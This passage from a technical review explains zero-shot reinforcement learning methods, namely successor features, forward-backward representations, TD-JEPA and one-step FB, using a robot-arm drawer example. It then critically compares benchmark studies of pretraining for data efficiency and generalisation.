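With codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and rewards 0, 1 and 1, this means solving 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ = 1 and *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ = 2. The solution is (0, 1), which fits all three rewards exactly.

Zero-shot methods handle the second obstacle by feeding *z* to the networks as an extra input, so each task vector has its own policy π_z and successor features F(*s*, *a*, *z*). The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*. Training draws many random task vectors. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) describe this training as alternating between estimating where the current policies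 go and shifting each policy towards actions with higher values.

As Jajoo and colleagues stress, these methods guarantee near-optimal policies only for rewards that are linear functions of the code, so the choice of code determines which tasks the system can handle. Suppose, for example, that the engineer wants the arm to hold the handle or have the drawer open, but not both, so the rewards for the same three states are 1, 1 and 0. Least squares gives the task vector (⅓, ⅓), which predicts rewards of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔. The only state with no reward therefore gets the highest prediction. An engineer who rewards only "holding, open" gets the same task vector and so the same policy, although the two rewards disagree in every state.

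The engineer can detect this kind of failure before the arm moves by computing ψ(*s*)·*z* for the labelled states and comparing it with the intended reward. A policy trained directly on rewards doesn't allow this check. A good match shows that the selection step chose a *z* for roughly the right reward, but not that the policy collects that reward well.

"Zero-shot" methods can still need reward labels. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) label 100,000 transitions to find the task vector for each task. Twenty episodes in OGBench's drawer-and-window scene would supply at most 15,000, since each is limited to 750 steps. Labeling is easy when a formula can compute the reward from old recordings, but laborious when a person has to judge each state.

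### Forward-backward representations

Successor features need a code ψ from somewhere. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, obtain it by factorising the successor measure itself. Their forward-backward method, FB for short, trains two networks, F and B, so that

M_z(*s*⁺, *a*⁺ | *s*, *a*) = F(*s*, *a*, *z*)·B(*s*⁺, *a*⁺) ρ(*s*⁺, *a*⁺)

where M_z is the successor measure of the policy π_z, now counted over pairs of states and actions, and ρ is the share of each pair in the data. As before, π_z takes the action with the highest F(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*. Touati and Ollivier think of F as a representation of a state's future and of B as a representation of the ways to reach a state. If the product is large, the second state is within reach of the first.

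It takes three steps to see why this would solve every task:

1. Insert the factorisation into the sum for Q. The value of π_z becomes F(*s*, *a*, *z*)·E[B(*s*⁺, *a*⁺)*r*(*s*⁺, *a*⁺)], where the expectation runs over the data.
2. Use that expectation as the task vector, *z*_r = E[B*r*]. The value of the policy with this task vector is then F(*s*, *a*, *z*_r)·*z*_r.
3. By definition, the policy takes the action that maximises this same expression. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own Q-values, and a policy with that property is optimal.

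The argument holds for any reward, so if F and B satisfy the definition exactly, a single pretrained pair provides an optimal policy for each one.

The task vector is an average of backward codes, weighted by reward, with no equations to solve. Jajoo and colleagues explain how this relates to least squares. F holds the successor features of a code equal to B multiplied by the inverse of B's second-moment matrix, so the code already includes the inversion that least squares requires.

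Training uses a temporal-difference loss. In the form that Zheng and colleagues give, it is

L = ½ E[ ( F(*s*, *a*, *z*)·B(*s*⁺, *a*⁺) − γF(*s′*, *a′*, *z*)·B(*s*⁺, *a*⁺) )² ] − (1 − γ) E[ F(*s*, *a*, *z*)·B(*s*, *a*) ]

with slowly changing target networks for the term that contains γ. The pair (*s*⁺, *a*⁺) is a random one from the data, and *a′* is the action that π_z takes in the next state. The squared term makes consecutive predictions agree, and the last term raises the score of the pair where the agent is now. Zheng and colleagues show that this amounts to a regression on the ratio M_z/ρ, with the network's own next-step estimate filling in for the unknown future. One feature of the loss causes trouble later: F determines the policy, and the policy determines the visits that F has to match.

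### TD-JEPA: predicting the code of the long-run future

TD-JEPA (Bagatella et al., October 2025) learns a similar factorisation through latent prediction. Its state encoder φ provides the policy's input, and its task encoder ψ defines the rewards that a task vector can express. A predictor T estimates the successor features of ψ from φ(*s*), an action and a task vector.

To see how, imagine drawing a future state from the successor measure of π_z and training T to predict its code. No single prediction can match every draw, and the squared error is smallest when T outputs their average, which is the vector of successor features up to a constant. But drawing such states would require running every policy in the family. The temporal-difference version needs only logged transitions:

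L = E[ ‖T(φ(*s*), *a*, *z*) − ψ(*s′*) − γT(φ(*s′*), *a′*, *z*)‖² ]

The action *a′* again comes from the policy π_z, and a stop-gradient blocks learning through the last two terms. In the drawer example, waiting for one step leaves the arm at "holding, closed", which has the code (1, 0), and pulling from there has successor features (1, 10). The recursive target for waiting is therefore (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 10) = (1.9, 9), which matches the direct sum.

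Each update goes through these steps:

1. Draw a batch of logged transitions and random task vectors, and let the current policy choose an action in each next state.
2. Compute the loss above, which trains φ and T.
3. Compute the same loss with the encoders' roles swapped and a second predictor, which trains ψ.
4. Add the penalty on codes that point in similar directions.
5. Adjust the policy to increase T(φ(*s*), *a*, *z*)·*z*, and move the target networks a little.

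Given a reward, TD-JEPA computes the task vector *z*_r by least squares on ψ, then feeds φ(*s*) and *z*_r to the policy without changing any weights. On benchmarks, it matches or outperforms earlier zero-shot methods, mainly when the input is images.

Because the encoders are separate, a probe that finds the lock in one does not show that the other encodes it, so an engineer has to check both. If ψ does not encode the lock, no task vector can express a reward for unlocking the drawer. If φ does not encode it, the engineer can still specify an unlocked drawer as the task, but the policy has no information about whether the drawer is already unlocked.

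### Why single coordinates need not mean anything

A task vector can help an engineer understand a policy, but its meaning depends on a choice of coordinates that the training losses do not determine. In the drawer example, the vector is (0, 1), which in the coordinates used there means that the open drawer matters and the handle doesn't. The rotated code of the robot arm had the same problem.

Rotate all three codes by 45 degrees and repeat the least-squares fit:

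| State | Reward | Original code | Rotated code | Predicted reward, either code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding, closed | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Free, open | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Holding, open | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 |
| Task vector | | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | |

Every prediction is unchanged, but both numbers in the task vector are now non-zero, as if the task penalised one feature and rewarded another.

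The same holds for forward-backward representations, and not only for rotations. Take any invertible matrix A, replace B with AB, and replace F with (Aᵀ)⁻¹F. The product stays the same, because the two matrices cancel:

( (Aᵀ)⁻¹F )·( AB ) = FᵀA⁻¹AB = F·B

The task vector for a given reward becomes A*z*_r. If the new F treats A*z* as the old one treated *z*, the values F·*z* are also unchanged, so each reward still selects a policy with the same behaviour. Zheng and colleagues note that rotating both representations leaves the product unchanged, and their proofs show that the policies can change if *z* does not rotate too. The extension to the whole system and its consequences for reading coordinates are derived from the definitions rather than found by experiment.

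A single coordinate of F, B or *z* therefore need not mean anything. For any non-zero task vector, one rotation puts its whole length into a single coordinate and another spreads it evenly over all of them, and neither changes what the robot does. If an engineer finds that coordinate 17 is large for every task that involves the drawer, the finding may hold only for that training run, because a second run with the same losses could produce an equally good system in which no coordinate behaves that way.

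The practical algorithms reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Jajoo and colleagues report that the FB implementation includes an orthogonality penalty to bring the solution closer to unique. Like the penalties used in latent prediction, it still permits rotation. Training also draws random task vectors from a sphere, which is unchanged by rotation. Readable coordinates could still arise by chance, or because the optimiser or network architecture favours some directions, but the losses don't encourage them, whereas a sparsity penalty would.

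Some quantities stay the same under a change of basis, including the predicted rewards ψ(*s*)·*z*, the values F·*z*, the estimated visits from one state to another, and whatever a linear probe can decode. These are safer to inspect than individual numbers in a code.

### What the TD-JEPA theorems cover

Bagatella and colleagues prove several results about an idealised version of their algorithm. This version assumes a finite number of states, stores the codes in tables, and uses a linear predictor that does not take actions as input and has one matrix T_z for each policy π_z. All policies share φ and ψ, and the product φT_zψᵀ represents the full table of visits under π_z.

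Codes that start out varied do not collapse if the predictors are always the best possible ones for the current codes. A best linear predictor makes errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs, so each update to the codes is at right angles to the codes themselves. The covariance of the codes therefore never changes.

The practical algorithm does not refit the predictors before every update, and it also includes the penalty on similar codes, which Bagatella and colleagues found important for performance. Results from Jajoo and colleagues suggest why such a penalty might matter. They studied a related method that predicts the codes of the next few states. With only a stop-gradient and a slowly changing target, the codes did not collapse, but they grew steadily more alike during training, which shrinks the set of rewards they can express. Even a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented this.

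**Low-rank factorisation.** The latent-prediction loss never looks at the table of visits. But Bagatella and colleagues show that its gradients equal those of a temporal-difference loss that fits φT_zψᵀ directly to the successor measure. Training on predictions therefore pushes the encoders towards a compressed version of the table. This result needs three assumptions:

- The columns of φ and of ψ are orthonormal.
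- The data contain every state equally often.
- Under every policy, moving from one state to another is exactly as likely as moving back.

The last assumption is severe because it excludes almost any policy that reaches a goal and remains there. The policy that pulls the drawer, lets go and stays put violates it, because the arm never returns to the closed drawer. In a world without randomness, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state can satisfy the assumption only by standing still or by moving back and forth between two states.

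Bagatella and colleagues also derive a version without these assumptions, which reweights the loss by the covariance of the codes and trains ψ on earlier states instead of later ones. Its factorisation error can only fall during training, but it may stop at a suboptimal solution. The temporal-difference form of this version is hard to train on a play log because its backward-in-time recursion has no form that depends on the action, so the practical algorithm is not the one with the strongest guarantee.

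**A bound on evaluation error.** If the codes have identity covariance, a good factorisation φT_zψᵀ of the table of visits gives good value estimates for every reward whose squared values over all states sum to at most 1. These estimates come from computing the reward's task vector and predicting the value of each policy from the codes. Their squared error, summed over states and averaged over policies, is at most the squared error of φT_zψᵀ as an approximation of the table.

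The training loss gives weaker assurance. The proof also bounds the factorisation error by the temporal-difference error multiplied by S/(1 − γ)², where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, this factor is 10 million, so even a tiny loss guarantees very little. The bound concerns how accurately the system evaluates its policies, not how good the selected policy is. The selected policy is optimal for every reward only if the factorisation is exact and every policy is optimal for its own task vector.

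### How many dimensions "every reward" takes

Zheng and colleagues prove that for a finite problem, exact forward-backward representations need at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. For any one policy, the table of visits between pairs has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A product of *d*-dimensional representations has a rank of at most *d*, so it cannot reproduce the table if *d* is smaller than the number of pairs.

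In the drawer example, suppose the backward codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the last belonging to "holding, open", and the data contain the three states equally often. Since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two codes, any forward vector must predict as many visits to "holding, open" as to the other two states together. After pulling, the true visit counts are 1 for "holding, open" and 0 and 9 for the others, so no choice of F fits them.

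The number of dimensions needed depends on definitions. Zheng and colleagues count the starting state-action pair as a visit and allow the reward to depend on the action, so they need one dimension per pair. Bagatella and colleagues start counting at the next state and use rewards that depend only on the state, so one dimension per state is enough. Neither count is practical. A small grid with 100 positions and four actions has 400 pairs, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many. In their benchmark experiments, Zheng and colleagues use 50 dimensions for ExoRL and 128 for OGBench.

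Short codes cannot represent some rewards. In the drawer example, rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give a task vector of (0, 0), because the contributions of the three states cancel. All predicted values are then zero, so they give the policy no basis for choosing between actions. If the engineer multiplies the reward by a thousand, the true values also grow by a factor of a thousand, but the predictions stay at zero. Zheng and colleagues use this scaling argument to prove that the error of a low-rank representation can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

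"Arbitrarily large" therefore refers partly to the scale of the reward, and the result is compatible with the bound for TD-JEPA, which limits that scale. The proof also shows only that some reward falls into the blind spot, not that anyone would want to use that reward. When Zheng and colleagues varied the code's length from 25 to 512, longer codes did not consistently perform better, so length was probably not what limited the method on those tasks. Still, the title of the 2021 paper overstates what the method can do, because a code of practical length can produce good policies for the rewards it expresses well but not for all rewards.

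### Whether forward-backward training converges

Even if the codes are long enough, training might not find the right ones. For a fixed policy, the usual recursion for Q is a contraction, so each application brings any two estimates closer together by at least a factor of γ, and repeated application leads to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues use a rotation to show that the forward-backward recursion is not a contraction. Rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged, so the distance between the original and rotated estimates is zero. But if *z* is not rotated too, the two versions can choose different actions, and their products then differ after one update, whereas a contraction would keep the distance at zero.

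The cause is that the policy and the representation depend on each other. Every change to F changes what the policies do, which changes the visits that F should predict. The proof shows only that the standard argument for convergence can't be used, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether training converges.

They also ran a small experiment in a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answers. They gave the codes nine dimensions, one for each state-action pair, to rule out the rank problem. After 100,000 training steps, the estimated visits still had a squared error of about 0.04. The Q-values also failed a consistency check. Doubling a reward and adding a constant should make the Q-values also double and shift by a constant, but they did not quite do so.

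The set-up may have caused part of that last failure. The experiment used a softmax instead of always choosing the best action. A softmax gives every action some probability, and it makes the policy change with the scale of the reward. But training also fell short at every softmax temperature and learning rate the researchers tried, and in a second world with five states.

### One-step forward-backward learning

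Zheng and colleagues remove the circularity by fixing the policy. Their variant, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of the behaviour that produced the data. It makes two small changes to the algorithm. The forward network no longer takes *z* as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the logged data instead of the current policy. The target is now fixed, so learning it is an ordinary regression problem.

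The task vector *z* for a new reward is still the average of B*r*, but F(*s*, *a*)·*z* is now the value of taking action *a* once and then behaving as in the log. One step of policy improvement then gives the new policy, which takes the action with the highest such value in every state.

In the three-state world, all errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, about 100,000 times smaller than for the original method. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is not quite even, because each method is measured against its own target and a fixed target is easier to match. The result confirms that the circular dependence was the obstacle in this small world, but it doesn't show that the resulting policies are better.

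They compared the methods on ten groups of ExoRL and OGBench tasks. One-step FB's average gain in zero-shot performance over FB is given as 24 per cent in the abstract and as 1.4 times in the caption of the results table. The average return rose from 246 to 645 on the four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 on the two-legged walker. Success also fell in one of the two ant mazes. They also used the selected policies as starting points for online training on two tasks, a robot jump and a drawer-and-window task. There, one-step FB was about 40 per cent more sample-efficient than FB.

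Later evidence makes the zero-shot gain look fragile. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the released code for one-step FB on the tasks Bagatella and colleagues had used. It reached an average return of 216 on ExoRL and a success rate of 14.1 per cent on OGBench. Bagatella and colleagues had reported 648 and 39.0 per cent for the original FB, which they had tuned and equipped with a separate state encoder. On the four-legged robot, this version of FB scored 596, more than twice what Zheng and colleagues obtained from their own implementation. Yao and colleagues took the FB scores from the earlier paper rather than rerunning FB, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. But the advantage of the one-step variant evidently depends on how strong a version of FB it is compared with.

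One-step FB gains a stable target but loses the guarantee of optimal policies. Suppose opening a locked drawer earns a reward of 1 and touching the window earns 0.3. In the logged data, the arm pulled the drawer only one time in ten after pressing the unlock button. Ignoring discounting, pressing the button is worth 0.1 under the logged behaviour and touching the window 0.3, so the one-step policy touches the window. A policy that pressed the button and then always pulled the drawer would earn 1, but finding it takes a second step of policy improvement.

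Yao and colleagues also evaluate actions under the logged behaviour. They score short sequences of actions by what that behaviour would earn afterwards, and prove that the ranking of two sequences also holds for a better policy if the gap between their scores is large enough. The gap must exceed the estimation error plus the difference in how much the better policy would gain over the logged one from where each sequence ends. The better policy gains 0.9 after the button and nothing after the window. This difference is far larger than the gap of 0.2 between the scores, so the condition fails.

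Fixing the policy makes the representation easier to check. The product of F and B then estimates how often the logged behaviour leads from one situation to another, which an engineer can also count in the log. In the original method, the product estimates this for policies that may never have run. Rotated solutions still fit equally well. For a small problem, the engineer could choose one set of axes with a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the table each accounts for, but a direction that accounts for many visits may still mix the grip with the lock.

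## Benchmark experiments on data efficiency

The theory describes which rewards a representation can express, but not how much data or training the resulting policy needs. Experiments have to settle that, and researchers use "data efficiency" for four different savings. For the engineer with the robot arm, they would be:

- Fewer transitions in total: the engineer records one hour of play instead of ten, and both stages of training use only that hour.
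- Fewer reward-labelled transitions: the engineer keeps all ten hours of play but labels ten episodes instead of twenty.
- Fewer later interactions: after pretraining, the arm practises at the real table for an hour instead of a day.
- Less training time: the data stay the same, but the computer finishes sooner.

Pretraining can reduce the amount of later interaction needed while increasing the total amount of data. For example, if ten extra hours of recorded play let a robot arm learn a task with five fewer hours of practice, the total rises by five hours.

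This section covers two studies in addition to those from earlier sections. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) pretrained agents on recordings of Atari games. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Park and Lee, 2025) pretrained value networks for simulated robots.

| Study | Saving measured | Data for pretraining and afterwards | Training runs per result |
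|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Nachum, offline tests | None of the four: higher scores from the same data | Same dataset | 5 |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Later interactions | 3 to 6 million recorded transitions, then 100,000 new ones | 10 |
| Park and colleagues | Transitions in total | Same reduced dataset | 3 or 5 |
| Landers and colleagues | Training time | Same dataset | 5 |
| Bagatella and colleagues, fine-tuning | Training time offline, later interactions online | Same dataset, plus new interactions online | 5 or 10 |

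None of these offline experiments tests the engineer's problem, in which the whole log is available and only the number of reward labels varies. The closest evidence comes from imitation learning and Atari experiments.

### What the 2021 studies found

Yang and Nachum tested pretraining objectives on four simulated robots from D4RL, using datasets from controllers that ranged from mediocre to expert. They trained each encoder for 200,000 steps, froze it, and then trained a policy for a million steps. They report that pretraining improved performance by an average of 1.5 times in imitation learning, 2.5 times in offline reinforcement learning and 15 per cent in online learning.

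The imitation test resembles the engineer's situation. The encoder learned from a large set of mediocre behaviour and about 10 or 25 expert episodes, and the policy then imitated only the expert episodes. Pretraining on the mediocre data helped the policy learn more from the few expert episodes.

The offline result is harder to interpret. The baseline algorithm used one penalty strength and one learning rate for every robot, although its developers had chosen both separately for each. Some of the gain from pretraining may therefore compensate for poor tuning of the baseline. Including rewards in pretraining also helped offline learning, but a play log has no rewards. A contrastive objective that used only states also did well, so the gain did not depend entirely on rewards.

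Yang and Nachum found that contrastive objectives worked best, while predicting the next state, or its encoding, worked poorly even after extensive tuning. They also found that in offline learning, a frozen encoder did slightly better than a fine-tuned one, and adding the pretraining objective as an auxiliary loss during policy training hurt performance badly. Later experiments revised many of these findings.

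Schwarzer and colleagues measured later interactions. After pretraining, their agents had 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of play. The score for a game is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester. Their method, SGI, adds up three pretraining losses: latent prediction, inverse dynamics, and goal-conditioned Q-learning with artificial rewards for reaching recorded states. The median score over the games depended strongly on who had produced the recordings:

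| Source of the pretraining data | Transitions per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0 | 0.343 |
| Random actions | 6 million | 0.326 |
| Agent exploring without game rewards | 6 million | 0.456 |
| Game-playing agents early in training | 5 million | 0.589 |
| Game-playing agent throughout training | 3 million | 0.679 |
| As above, with a larger network | 6 million | 0.753 |

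Pretraining on the 3 million transitions roughly doubled the median score for the same number of later interactions, but the pretrained agent used 31 times as many transitions in total as the agent without pretraining. The agents whose play was recorded had learned from the games' rewards, in runs of up to 50 million steps. SGI does not use those rewards, but its recordings show the states that reward-seeking agents reach. A robot's random play log would be closer to the rows with random or exploratory data, where the gain was small or absent.

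Pretraining recordings need not come from experts. In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti pretrained an encoder on recordings of the video game Pokémon Red before training a policy online. Recordings from a biased random policy that started in many different situations gave better results than recordings from a trained expert with the same range of starts. They varied the kind of data, not the amount, but their result suggests that the skill of whoever collected a dataset is not a reliable measure of its value for pretraining.

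The benefit on Atari also required a large enough network. With the small network that was then standard, SGI reached a median score of 0.423, against 0.415 for a nearly equivalent agent without pretraining. The mean score was higher with pretraining, at 0.914 against 0.704, so a few games accounted for much of the gain.

Latent prediction alone gave a median of 0.009, far worse than no pretraining, because the codes partly collapsed. Adding inverse dynamics raised the median to 0.629. Collapse may also have contributed to latent prediction's poor results in Yang and Nachum's comparison.

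Bagatella and colleagues later compared latent prediction with a contrastive loss in otherwise matching zero-shot systems, both with a penalty on similar codes. On image-based ExoRL tasks, latent prediction earned an average return of 598 and the contrastive version 437. On OGBench with exact states, both succeeded in about 35 per cent of attempts. The team tried the same number of settings for each main method, so unlucky settings are a less likely explanation for these results than they would be in a comparison with untuned baselines. The 2021 ranking of objectives therefore does not hold in general, at least when latent prediction is protected against collapse.

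### Pretraining a Q-network on less data

Park and colleagues asked whether pretraining can reduce the total number of transitions needed. They split the Q-network into a large shared backbone *h* and a small output layer *f*, so that Q(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*h*(*s*, *a*)). In the first stage, they replaced *f* with a different output layer *g* and trained *g*(*h*(*s*, *a*)) to predict the next state by minimising the squared error. In the second stage, they attached *f* and trained the Q-network with an ordinary offline algorithm, starting from the pretrained backbone. Both stages used the same reduced dataset, so the pretrained version had no extra transitions. The policy was a separate network and was not pretrained.

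The main tests used three D4RL robots with five datasets each. A score of 100 on one dataset roughly matches an expert, so expert performance on all 15 would total about 1,500. With the full datasets, pretraining raised the total from 989 to 1,148 for TD3+BC, from 1,041 to 1,118 for implicit Q-learning, and from 764 to 1,136 for conservative Q-learning.

Park and colleagues created reduced datasets by keeping 1, 3, 10 or 30 per cent of the transitions. With 10 per cent of the data, pretrained TD3+BC beat plain TD3+BC trained on the full dataset at every level of data quality. On medium-quality data, 3 per cent was enough to match or beat it, and on random data, 1 per cent was enough for two of the three robots. In their abstract, they state more generally that their approach with 10 per cent of the data outperforms standard algorithms trained on all of it.

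Their own detailed scores contradict this for implicit Q-learning:

| Algorithm | No pretraining, all data | Pretrained, 10% | Pretrained, 30% | Pretrained, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, 15 datasets | 1,041 | 975 | 1,069 | 1,118 |
| AWAC, 12 datasets | 538 | 1,003 | 1,021 | 1,002 |

(AWAC is another offline algorithm that trains a policy by weighted imitation. Its totals leave out the three datasets with no baseline score.)

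With implicit Q-learning and pretraining, 30 per cent of the data was enough to match the results of using all of it without pretraining, but 10 per cent was not. Most of the shortfall at 10 per cent came from the "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything an agent did while it was learning. On one of them, the walker scored 73.9 with all the data and no pretraining, but 39.1 with pretraining and a tenth of the data.

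The AWAC row looks far better, but the comparison lacks a score for plain AWAC on the reduced data. If pretrained AWAC does equally well with a tenth of the data, perhaps most of these transitions are redundant and plain AWAC would lose little too. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of pretraining from redundancy in the datasets.

Redundancy is plausible because the researchers shrank the D4RL datasets by drawing single transitions at random, so a 10 per cent sample still includes moments from nearly every episode. An engineer who records for a tenth of the time gets only a tenth of the episodes, which may leave out some situations entirely. A second test, on ExoRL's walking task, comes closer to that case because it kept only the earliest part of each dataset. In that test, TD3 with pretraining and 10 per cent of the data beat plain TD3 with all of it, for data from three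 different exploration methods. Each result comes from only three training runs.

The way scores were selected also favours the pretrained versions. Park and colleagues evaluated most agents every 5,000 steps over a million steps and reported the best score, but they took most of the D4RL baselines from earlier publications. If a policy's true score stayed at 80 and each evaluation had random noise with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 200 independent evaluations would average about 94. An engineer with only logged data could not identify the best checkpoint, because that requires running the policy.

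Published baselines vary. For plain TD3+BC on the medium-quality hopper data, Park and colleagues report a score of 67.0 in their main comparison and 99.5 in an appendix, possibly because the two scores come from different versions of the dataset. With pretraining, the score was 71.5, which is 4.5 points above the first baseline and 28 points below the second.

The Adroit robot-hand benchmark is a more natural test of learning from small datasets, since some of its datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations per task. Pretraining raised the total score across the four tasks with these datasets from 217 to 228 for AWAC, from 124 to 130 for implicit Q-learning and from 22 to 23 for TD3+BC. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the door-opening task, AWAC's score fell from 61 to 30. The large data savings on the walking robots may therefore not carry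 over to difficult manipulation tasks with only a few demonstrations.

The next-state loss also may not have to come first. When the researchers skipped pretraining and added this loss while training TD3+BC, the total was 1,119, compared with 1,148 with pretraining and 989 for the plain algorithm. About four fifths of the gain came without a separate first stage. Yang and Nachum found the opposite for auxiliary losses in offline learning, but they used a different algorithm and objective.

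The two studies agree more about next-state prediction than their main results suggest. Yang and Nachum froze their encoders and got poor results from next-state prediction. When Park and colleagues froze everything except the last linear layer, the total for TD3+BC fell to 802, well below the plain algorithm's total. Next-state prediction seems to give the Q-network a good starting point, but not features it can use unchanged.

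Park and colleagues explain their gains through the rank of the features, meaning the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If the backbone stays fixed and *f* is linear, the Q-network can only represent combinations of the features. The error then has the bound

‖Q̂ − Q‖ ≤ ‖ΠQ − Q‖ / (1 − γ)

where Q̂ is the learned solution, Q the true value function and ΠQ its projection onto what the features can represent. The bars stand for the largest error over all states and actions. The researchers found that pretrained networks had features of higher rank, which leaves more room to represent Q. But extra directions help only if they bring the features closer to the true Q. The bound also has no term for the size of the dataset, so it can't by itself explain why pretraining would help more when data are scarce.

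### SPIN and the mix of behaviour in the data

SPIN learns how joint settings go together before it learns a policy, and its benefit depended on the kind of data. Landers and colleagues compared it with the same transformer trained at the same time as the policy, and with a simpler factored policy that chooses each joint's setting separately. All three used implicit Q-learning on four simulated bodies. The returns below are averages over the four bodies, and the times are totals for reaching 95 per cent of the factored policy's final return.

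| Data collected by | Factored policy, return | Joint learning, return | SPIN, return | Joint learning, minutes | SPIN, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policies | 341.8 | 343.0 | 345.2 | 175 | 46 |
| Partly and fully trained policies | 724.7 | 733.3 | 753.2 | 308 | 62 |
| Random, partly and fully trained policies | 388.3 | 438.9 | 499.2 | 100 | 38 |
| Fully trained policies | 778.1 | 773.1 | 778.7 | 262 | 77 |
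| Average return or total time | 558.2 | 572.1 | 594.1 | 845 | 223 |

On expert data, SPIN's return was almost the same as that of the factored policy, which ignores how the joints work together. When the logged actions are mostly good and consistent, imitating each joint separately already produces good movement. SPIN also had almost no advantage on data from partly trained policies. The actions in this data are worse, but they also come from policies at a similar level of training.

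A mixed dataset may pair the same body position with an expert's step, a clumsy step and a random twitch, so knowing which settings belong together should help most here. On the mixture that included random actions, SPIN's return was 14 per cent higher than with joint learning. The largest improvement was on the humanoid, where the return rose from 237 to 330, or about three standard deviations.

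The amount of data may also have contributed. The mixture with random actions holds 200,000 transitions, and the mixture without them holds 2 million. SPIN gained more on the smaller mixture, which is consistent with pretraining helping most when data are scarce. But the larger mixture is tied for the largest dataset in the study, and SPIN still gained more on it than on data from a single level of training, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Running all the methods on a random tenth of the larger mixture would help separate the two effects.

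Not every pretraining objective helped. On the small mixture, Landers and colleagues also tested RePreM, an earlier method that pretrains on whole sequences of states and actions. Its average return was 372, below even the factored policy's 388, and its pretraining took about 588 minutes per body, compared with 2.5 for SPIN.

SPIN saved time on every kind of data, including expert data, where it barely improved the return. After 10,000 policy updates on expert data, 1 per cent of the full training run, it had reached 91 per cent of the factored policy's final return, compared with 31 per cent for joint learning. SPIN may therefore be worth using even when it doesn't lead to a better policy.

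Unlike most of these studies, Landers and colleagues include pretraining in the times they report for SPIN, but their figures are not quite consistent. For the larger mixture, they report 87 minutes for 100 rounds of pretraining across the four bodies, but 62 minutes for pretraining and policy learning together. The 62-minute figure may reflect fewer rounds of pretraining, since 20 were enough for SPIN to beat the factored policy. Even if the 87 minutes were added to the 62, SPIN would take about half as long as joint learning.

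### Fine-tuning with frozen and trainable encoders

Bagatella and colleagues also tested how quickly further training improves TD-JEPA's zero-shot policies. They used TD3 to continue training the policy and value estimates for a task on a reward-labelled dataset. They did this mainly for the hardest image-based task in each of four ExoRL domains, such as making the walker run. One version updated the whole system, and another kept the state encoder frozen.

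In offline fine-tuning, the pretrained agents improved much faster than agents trained from scratch and matched the performance that TD3 reached after long training. Some of this advantage came from the pretrained policy. The encoder also contributed, because agents that kept only the pretrained encoder and learned everything else anew started with near-zero performance but still improved faster than agents trained from scratch.

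Bagatella and colleagues describe the pretrained agents' faster improvement as sample efficiency. In the offline experiment, however, the agents trained from scratch had the same labelled dataset, so the pretrained agents needed fewer training updates but no less data. That comparison also leaves out the 2 million updates of pretraining on ExoRL. The researchers started fine-tuning from their best zero-shot run, so a typical run might show a smaller advantage. They repeated the experiment online, where agents also collected new transitions, and faster improvement there does mean fewer interactions after pretraining.

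The frozen encoder was often good enough, but on ExoRL it limited how far some policies could improve. Freezing only the convolutional layers, which process the image first, mostly removed this limit. In a large ant maze from OGBench, however, frozen encoders could do better than fully fine-tuned ones. The researchers show these results only as learning curves.

Studies of online reinforcement learning suggest why full fine-tuning can hurt performance. On Atari, Schwarzer and colleagues got a median score of 0.429 when they fine-tuned the encoder at the normal learning rate, 0.499 when they froze it, and 0.679 when they fine-tuned it at a hundredth of the normal rate. They suspect that large early updates destroy useful features before the agent has learned much about the game. Campese and Moschitti likewise found that an agent with a frozen encoder earned more reward in Pokémon Red than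 one with a fully fine-tuned encoder.

These results differ sharply from the fall to 802 when Park and colleagues froze their backbone and trained only one linear layer on the task. Bagatella and colleagues instead kept several trainable layers above the encoder, which could recombine its features. An engineer who wants to inspect a fixed representation can therefore often freeze the encoder with little loss in performance, provided that the network above it is large enough. More of the policy's computation then happens in that network, and inspecting the encoder does not show how the network combines the features.

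## Benchmark experiments on generalisation

A policy that learns from little data can still fail when its task or its surroundings change. Researchers call success under any such change "generalisation", but a method can cope with one kind of change and fail at another. For the robot arm, the main kinds would be:

- New goals: after training, the engineer specifies an arrangement of the table for the arm to reach.
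- New rewards: after training, the engineer specifies a reward, such as one for holding the gripper high while the drawer is open.
- New combinations of familiar behaviour, or "stitching": one recording shows the arm unlocking the drawer and another shows it opening an unlocked drawer, and the arm has to do both in turn.
- Altered observations: the camera image is noisy, or the table has a different colour.
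- Physical robots: a policy trained in simulation has to control real motors.

### New goals

Dual goal codes describe a goal by its distance from every state. Park and colleagues tested them on 20 OGBench tasks, 13 with exact states as input and 7 with images. The policy received the goal either in its raw form or as one of five learned codes. To see whether the choice of algorithm mattered, the researchers trained policies on the state-based tasks with three different learners. These were the average success rates, in per cent:

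| Goal given as | Implicit value learning | Contrastive reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | 34 | 33 | 20 |
| Dual code | 41 | 39 | 23 |
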